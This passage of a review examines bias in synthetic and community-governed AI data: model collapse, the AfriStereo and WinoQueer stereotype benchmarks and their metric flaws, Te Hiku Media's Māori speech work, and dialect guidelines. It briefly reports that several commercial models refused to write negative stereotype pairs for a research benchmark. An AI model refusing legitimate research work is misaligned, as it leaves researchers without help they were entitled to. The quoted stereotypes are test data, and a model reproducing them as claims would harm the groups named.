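STAR reduced unfairness in several experiments but could not fully prevent collapse on CelebA. It usually preserved groups better when applied to the image generators than when applied only to the models that labeled images. Wyllie and colleagues warn that repeatedly selecting the same minority images may expose them to more rounds of copying and labeling errors. Using half real data slowed the loops considerably, although corrective sampling then made less difference.

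The method did worst on race. FairFace is a collection of faces with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups, but the first generator, trained directly on it before the loop began, produced too few usable images of the six non-white groups. The automatic race labels were also biased, which may account for some of this shortage. Corrective sampling of the labeled images did not improve fairness.

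### Untested groups and larger models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that training on generated text can give a model a caricatured version of its teacher's social biases, and that each round compounds the effect. The text experiments described here support this only for gender, in English biographies, with a model of half a billion parameters. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) also studies gender, using three rounds of generated instructions and the small model Gemma-2-2b.

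No published experiment appears to have measured how recursive training on text changes the portrayal of race, disability or sexuality, or the use of minority dialects. FairFace involves race, but only in images. Women and men both appear often in training text, so the evidence on gender may not apply to small minorities, which could be misrepresented more strongly or disappear altogether.

Much larger models might also respond differently, because they start with far more knowledge and their developers usually filter generated text and mix it with other data. Repeating the biography experiment at that scale would be expensive, but researchers could use small models now to test how retraining affects a dialect. They could train several series of models on conversations in African American English, keeping the original conversations in every round for some series but not for others, and count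 how often habitual "be" occurs in the output. Speakers of the dialect could then judge whether the surviving examples still follow its rules.

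## Data made or governed by the communities it describes

The people a dataset describes can choose its questions, supply its examples, judge its labels, or decide whether anyone may use it. The developers Kapania and colleagues interviewed had not settled how much weight to give community members' answers, and projects that involve members have given them very different amounts of control.

### Stereotypes collected in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria

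StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, draw on American examples and omit Kenyan stereotypes about the Luo and Nigerian stereotypes about the Igbo. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 107 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media and personal contacts, to collect such stereotypes. The survey, in English and French, used open-ended questions about gender, age, professions, ethnic groups and religion.

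The answers contained 1,163 distinct stereotypes, including 343 about gender and 184 about ethnic groups. Some were hostile, such as "Muslims are terrorists", while others were flattering, such as the belief that Serer people in Senegal are strong-minded.

The volunteers supplied the examples, but the researchers chose the categories, and team members who had lived in the three countries checked the entries. Volunteers could report beliefs about groups they did not belong to. Le Beux and colleagues give the volunteers' country, age and gender but not their ethnicity or religion, so it is unclear whether any Muslims or Igbo people took part. About 73 volunteers came from Nigeria and only about 12 from Senegal. The survey therefore records what some people in these countries say about one another, which suits a test for stereotypes, but it does not show how each group describes itself.

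### What the model tests found

For each stereotype, the researchers wrote an opposite, such as "Women are uncaring" for "Women are caring". Where no natural opposite existed, they added "not". They then calculated

bias score = ln *P*(stereotype) − ln *P*(opposite),

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the sentence. The bias preference ratio is the share of pairs with a score above 0, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

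Nine of the 11 open models tested, released between 2019 and 2024, significantly preferred the stereotypes, with ratios from 0.63 to 0.78. The five newest scored at least 0.70, and Llama 3.2 3B scored highest. The other two, older models trained on biomedical and financial text, scored 0.55 and 0.50.

These ratios may overstate the bias, because "caring" is a much more common word than "uncaring", whoever the sentence is about. Suppose a model assigns "Women are caring" 50 times the probability of its opposite, and "Men are caring" 30 times. The scores are 3.9 for women and 3.4 for men, so gender accounts for only 0.5 of the score for women. Adding "not" also makes a sentence longer, which usually lowers its probability. Qwen 2.5 7B assigned the stereotype a higher probability in every pair about professions, which may have more to do with wording than with prejudice.

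The clearest results concerned age, profession and gender. Bias about ethnic groups, the subject on which the American tests offer least, appeared less consistently.

The ratio can't detect idealization either. Suppose 60% of the stereotypes are insulting and 40% are flattering. A model that always chose the kinder sentence would choose every flattering stereotype and no insulting ones. Its ratio would be 0.40, so it would seem to resist stereotypes. Separate ratios for insulting and flattering stereotypes would reveal this, and the researchers could calculate them easily because they had already used software to sort the traits into positive and negative.

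### Generated stereotypes and their opposites

Le Beux and colleagues then used language models to add 3,917 pairs. They started with DeepSeek-V3 because GPT-5, Claude and Gemini refused to write negative content. After a first check, the team considered about 95% of DeepSeek's 500 pairs appropriate and generated more with the synthetic data platform MostlyAI.

Generated pairs now make up 77% of the collection, and their subjects differ from the volunteers'. Ethnic stereotypes account for 16% of the volunteers' statements and 36% of the generated ones. The generated stereotypes are also more specific, such as "Fulani herders are always armed and looking for a fight". Nobody has yet established how many of these stereotypes are familiar to people in the three countries. If a model invented some of them, a benchmark that used them would test other models for prejudices that no community holds.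 The researchers are still validating the generated pairs, which they kept separate and left out of the reported tests.

Some of the generated opposites are insults, because some of the original stereotypes are compliments. Using the opposites in a test doesn't idealize anyone, since an ideal model would show no preference between a stereotype and its opposite. But if a developer trained a model on the kinder sentences to correct it, the model could learn that Kikuyu businessmen never cheat their partners, which replaces an insulting stereotype with a flattering one. Le Beux and colleagues instead recommend training on more varied, contemporary text about Africans. The volunteers could have supplied some of that text if the survey had also asked about their own lives.

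### Stereotypes reported by LGBTQ+ people

Two years earlier, for *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) had put similar questions to the people being stereotyped. In an online survey, 295 LGBTQ+ adults described stereotypes that had harmed them personally. The researchers condensed the most common ones into 182 phrases, then combined these with sentence patterns, names, pronouns and identities to make 45,540 sentence pairs.

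In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group, and the other applies the same phrase to someone straight or cisgender. Each sentence's score counts only the probabilities of the words the two sentences share. The trait is the same in both, which avoids the problem with "caring" and "uncaring". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about the LGBTQ+ identity scores higher, so 50 is ideal.

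On average, the twenty models favored the version about LGBTQ+ people 66.5% of the time, about twice as often as the other version. Scores ranged from 55.8% to 79.8%. Bias was strongest against asexual people, at 75.9%. All the models, such as BERT and GPT-2, are now obsolete.

The researchers then trained 16 of the models further, either on 118,894 news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or on 4.3 million tweets. They had hypothesized in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) that the tweets would work better, because queer people's own writing should correct a model more than journalists' writing about them. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how far the models were from 50 on average.

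| Further training | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News articles | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

After training on tweets, half of the models scored below 50, meaning they now applied the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. Their scores offset the bias remaining in the other half, bringing the average close to the ideal of 50. When bias is measured as distance from 50, the tweets' advantage over the news articles is much smaller.

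It is also unclear how many of the tweets came from LGBTQ+ people. The researchers found them by searching for the bill numbers of anti-transgender legislation and for hashtags, many of which expressed support for transgender rights. A straight supporter's tweet would therefore count as community text. The tweets may have worked better because they were supportive, regardless of who wrote them. The gains from training were smaller for nonbinary and asexual people than for LGBTQ+ people in general, and for nonbinary people the news articles worked better than the tweets.

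### Te Hiku Media and control over Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, controls its data at every stage. It has archived Māori-language recordings since 1990 and wanted software to transcribe them. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the broadcaster first sought the support of elders and recorded their voices, then asked the public to read phrases aloud. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days. Te Hiku Media used their recordings, more than 300 hours in total, to build what Mahelona and Jones (2020) describe in *Indigenous ASR* as the first speech recognizer for Māori.

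In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains that its license follows the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The organization looks after the recordings under Māori custom without claiming to own them, and any benefit must return to the people the recordings came from. It does not release the data openly, because many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology.

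*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes language software that outsiders can use only if they sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, or mining Māori data.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the recognizer's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. The team also switched to a better model design, so community control can't account for all of the improvement.

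That control let Te Hiku Media's language specialists hold back a new version of the recognizer, even though it had a lower error rate. In the far north, many native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo", although the spelling stays the same. The new version had begun to turn *whakamua* ("forward") into "haka mua", which makes no sense. As can happen with hate-speech detectors, the overall score had improved while results for one group got worse. The specialists were willing to accept another new error, a confusion between two tense markers, because either marker left the sentence grammatical.

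The agreement binds only those who sign it, so a company that copied Māori speech from the web would not need Te Hiku Media's permission under it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves, and that its Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that the technologist Amber Craig urged Māori in November 2026 to keep their data in Māori hands.

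The table shows who made the main decisions in each project.

| Project | Questions | Examples | Checking | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriStereo | Researchers | Volunteers from three countries | Reviewers with experience of those countries | Open to other researchers |
| WinoQueer | Researchers | LGBTQ+ adults | Researchers | Open to other researchers |
| Te Hiku Media | Te Hiku Media | Māori speakers | Māori language specialists | Te Hiku Media decides |

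### Guidelines for dialect resources

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes rules for using language models to build dialect dictionaries, text collections and similar resources. The paradox is that a model can speed up this work while erasing what makes a dialect distinctive. Arabic speakers, for example, use regional dialects in speech but Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. A model writing Tunisian Arabic may mark the future with the standard *sawfa* instead of the Tunisian *besh*. Thousands of such replacements would make the resource useless as a record of Tunisian speech.

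| Guideline | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep human text as the main material | Generated text displacing rare forms |
| 2. Have the model draft from real examples | Drift toward whatever the model finds likely |
| 3. Keep original spellings beside standardized ones | Loss of clues to pronunciation and identity |
| 4. Name the dialect in the prompt and forbid translation | The model's preference for the dominant variety |
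| 5. Have native speakers and experts review everything | Errors that automatic measures miss |
| 6. Label generated text and test its effects before training on it | Model collapse |
| 7. Track how often dialect features occur | Unnoticed loss of variety |
| 8. Give speakers a say in scope, labels and release | Outsiders taking data without sharing control |
| 9. Settle ownership and restrict access where necessary | Political danger, discrimination and appropriation |
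| 10. Publish every processing step | Hidden sources of harm |
| 11. Audit regularly for replaced dialect forms | A gradual shift toward the prestigious variety |
| 12. Maintain and correct the resource | Harms that appear later, and changes in the language |

Zaghouani acknowledges not having tested the guidelines. The paper contains no experiments, and nobody has studied whether people who build such resources find the guidelines usable. Zaghouani suggests some numerical limits, such as a maximum of 20% generated text, but gives no evidence for them.

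Other research supports some of the rules indirectly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original text limits the damage from recursive training, and Te Hiku Media's specialists caught an error that the main measure had missed. Results from naming the dialect in the prompt are less encouraging. When Dunlap and McCoy did this for African American English, GPT-4o mini overused habitual "be" in tweets, so anyone who tracks dialect features should look for overuse as well as loss.

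### PromptGuard

*PromptGuard* (Nguyen, Vu and Dao, 2025) tries to prevent harmful portrayals through prompting. The framework first identifies which vulnerable group a request concerns. It then shows the model examples of harmful and safe text about that group, adds ethical principles, and checks the output before releasing it. The authors say community members should ideally help write the principles.

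The PromptGuard paper claims a 25–30% reduction in harm, based on a mathematical argument rather than measurements. The argument assumes that the examples already cover the relevant harms and that a formula can score how harmful a text is, which are the hardest parts of the problem. The paper describes 2,500 test items, including 1,200 prompts about eight vulnerable populations, but reports no measured results for them. Its privacy figures, for instance, come from "expected analysis". PromptGuard is therefore a testable design, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

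### What participation costs

Small samples are the most obvious weakness of community projects. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that their survey underrepresented Black, Hispanic, Native American and older people and excluded anyone who did not speak English. Le Beux and colleagues reached mostly urban people with internet access. Better samples would require travel, interpreters and pay.

Participation also takes time and can be painful. The AfriStereo volunteers contributed about 11 distinct stereotypes each without compensation. The WinoQueer survey asked people to recall prejudice that had harmed them, although it warned them beforehand and let them skip questions. If every developer asked the same small minority for help, its members could spend many unpaid hours correcting products that other people sell.

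Members also disagree. WinoQueer uses "gay" only for men, although many women call themselves gay. Māori dialects differ too. As 1News reported in *What is real?* (2025), people in Taranaki pronounce *whakarongo* as "w'akarongo", so a single synthetic Māori voice would favor some tribes' pronunciation over others'. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) announced the first AI voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, part of an effort to let each tribe provide its own. Zaghouani recommends recording reviewers' disagreements as evidence of variation instead of treating them as mistakes.

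Deciding who may speak for a group can be hard. Te Hiku Media has trustees who represent its five tribes, and it consults elders. LGBTQ+ people and speakers of a dialect scattered across several countries have no comparable body. If researchers choose the representatives themselves, they keep much of the power they meant to share. Even at Te Hiku Media, only two or three language and data specialists review each model.

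Real data can also expose people. Zaghouani warns that speakers of some dialects face political danger, and suggests removing precise locations and limiting who may see sensitive material. Kukutai describes an app from the Māori company Āhau that families use to record their genealogies. The records stay encrypted on the families' own devices or on a computer that belongs to their kinship group, and the company keeps no copy. But Te Hiku Media points out that when communities withhold knowledge to protect it, their own members may lose access to it.

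### Choices that synthetic data hides

Making synthetic data doesn't require anyone to recruit, pay or protect participants, but someone still decides which groups to include, how to describe them, which model to use and when the result is good enough. Often this is a developer who belongs to none of the groups. Le Beux and colleagues could use DeepSeek but not GPT-5 because the companies had made different decisions about what their models may write. No African community took part in those decisions, which affected which African stereotypes entered the collection.

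Users seldom see who made such choices. Dalton-Reedy (2026) reports in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* that Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, wants anyone learning signs from AI to ask whether Deaf people were involved. She considers the risk of misrepresentation very high in health care and in court.

The position statement *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?* bases its objection on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. One form occurs when a listener believes a speaker less because of a stereotype. Another occurs when people lack shared concepts to describe their own experience. For example, a transgender patient whose doctor keeps asking about her transition can complain more easily if the problem has a name.

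A persona prompt can cause an extreme form of the first kind of injustice. The model generates an answer from what others believe about the group, as outsiders have long done when speaking for disabled people, and no real person is present to contradict it. Participation lets members of the group contradict such answers. It also improves accuracy, because members know things that outsiders miss, as the Māori specialists did.

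The statement also raises a practical problem. To find out whether generated answers match a group's views, researchers must collect real answers, which they could use instead. A small real sample might be enough to check a large generated one, but researchers would still need about 96 randomly chosen members to estimate what share of the group holds an opinion to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many answers the model generates. A study that planned to survey only 100 people would therefore avoid almost none of that surveying by using generated data.

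### Combining members' data with generated data

Te Hiku Media provides the best evidence for a mixed approach. Its engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the recognizer to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of community recordings, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. The new version spelled the northern words well enough for the specialists to approve it, and its overall error rate fell further. The engineers added both kinds of data at once, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

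WinoQueer used software to turn each of the 182 phrases into about 250 pairs by changing the names, identities and sentence patterns. This made the results less dependent on any one wording, while every claim about LGBTQ+ people still came from a respondent. Any stereotypes that the respondents didn't mention were still missing.

AfriStereo's generated pairs add new claims, so people who would recognize those claims need to check them. Le Beux and colleagues could pay people in the three countries to mark the stereotypes they have heard before. If three people each spent ten seconds on every generated pair, the work would take about 33 hours in total.
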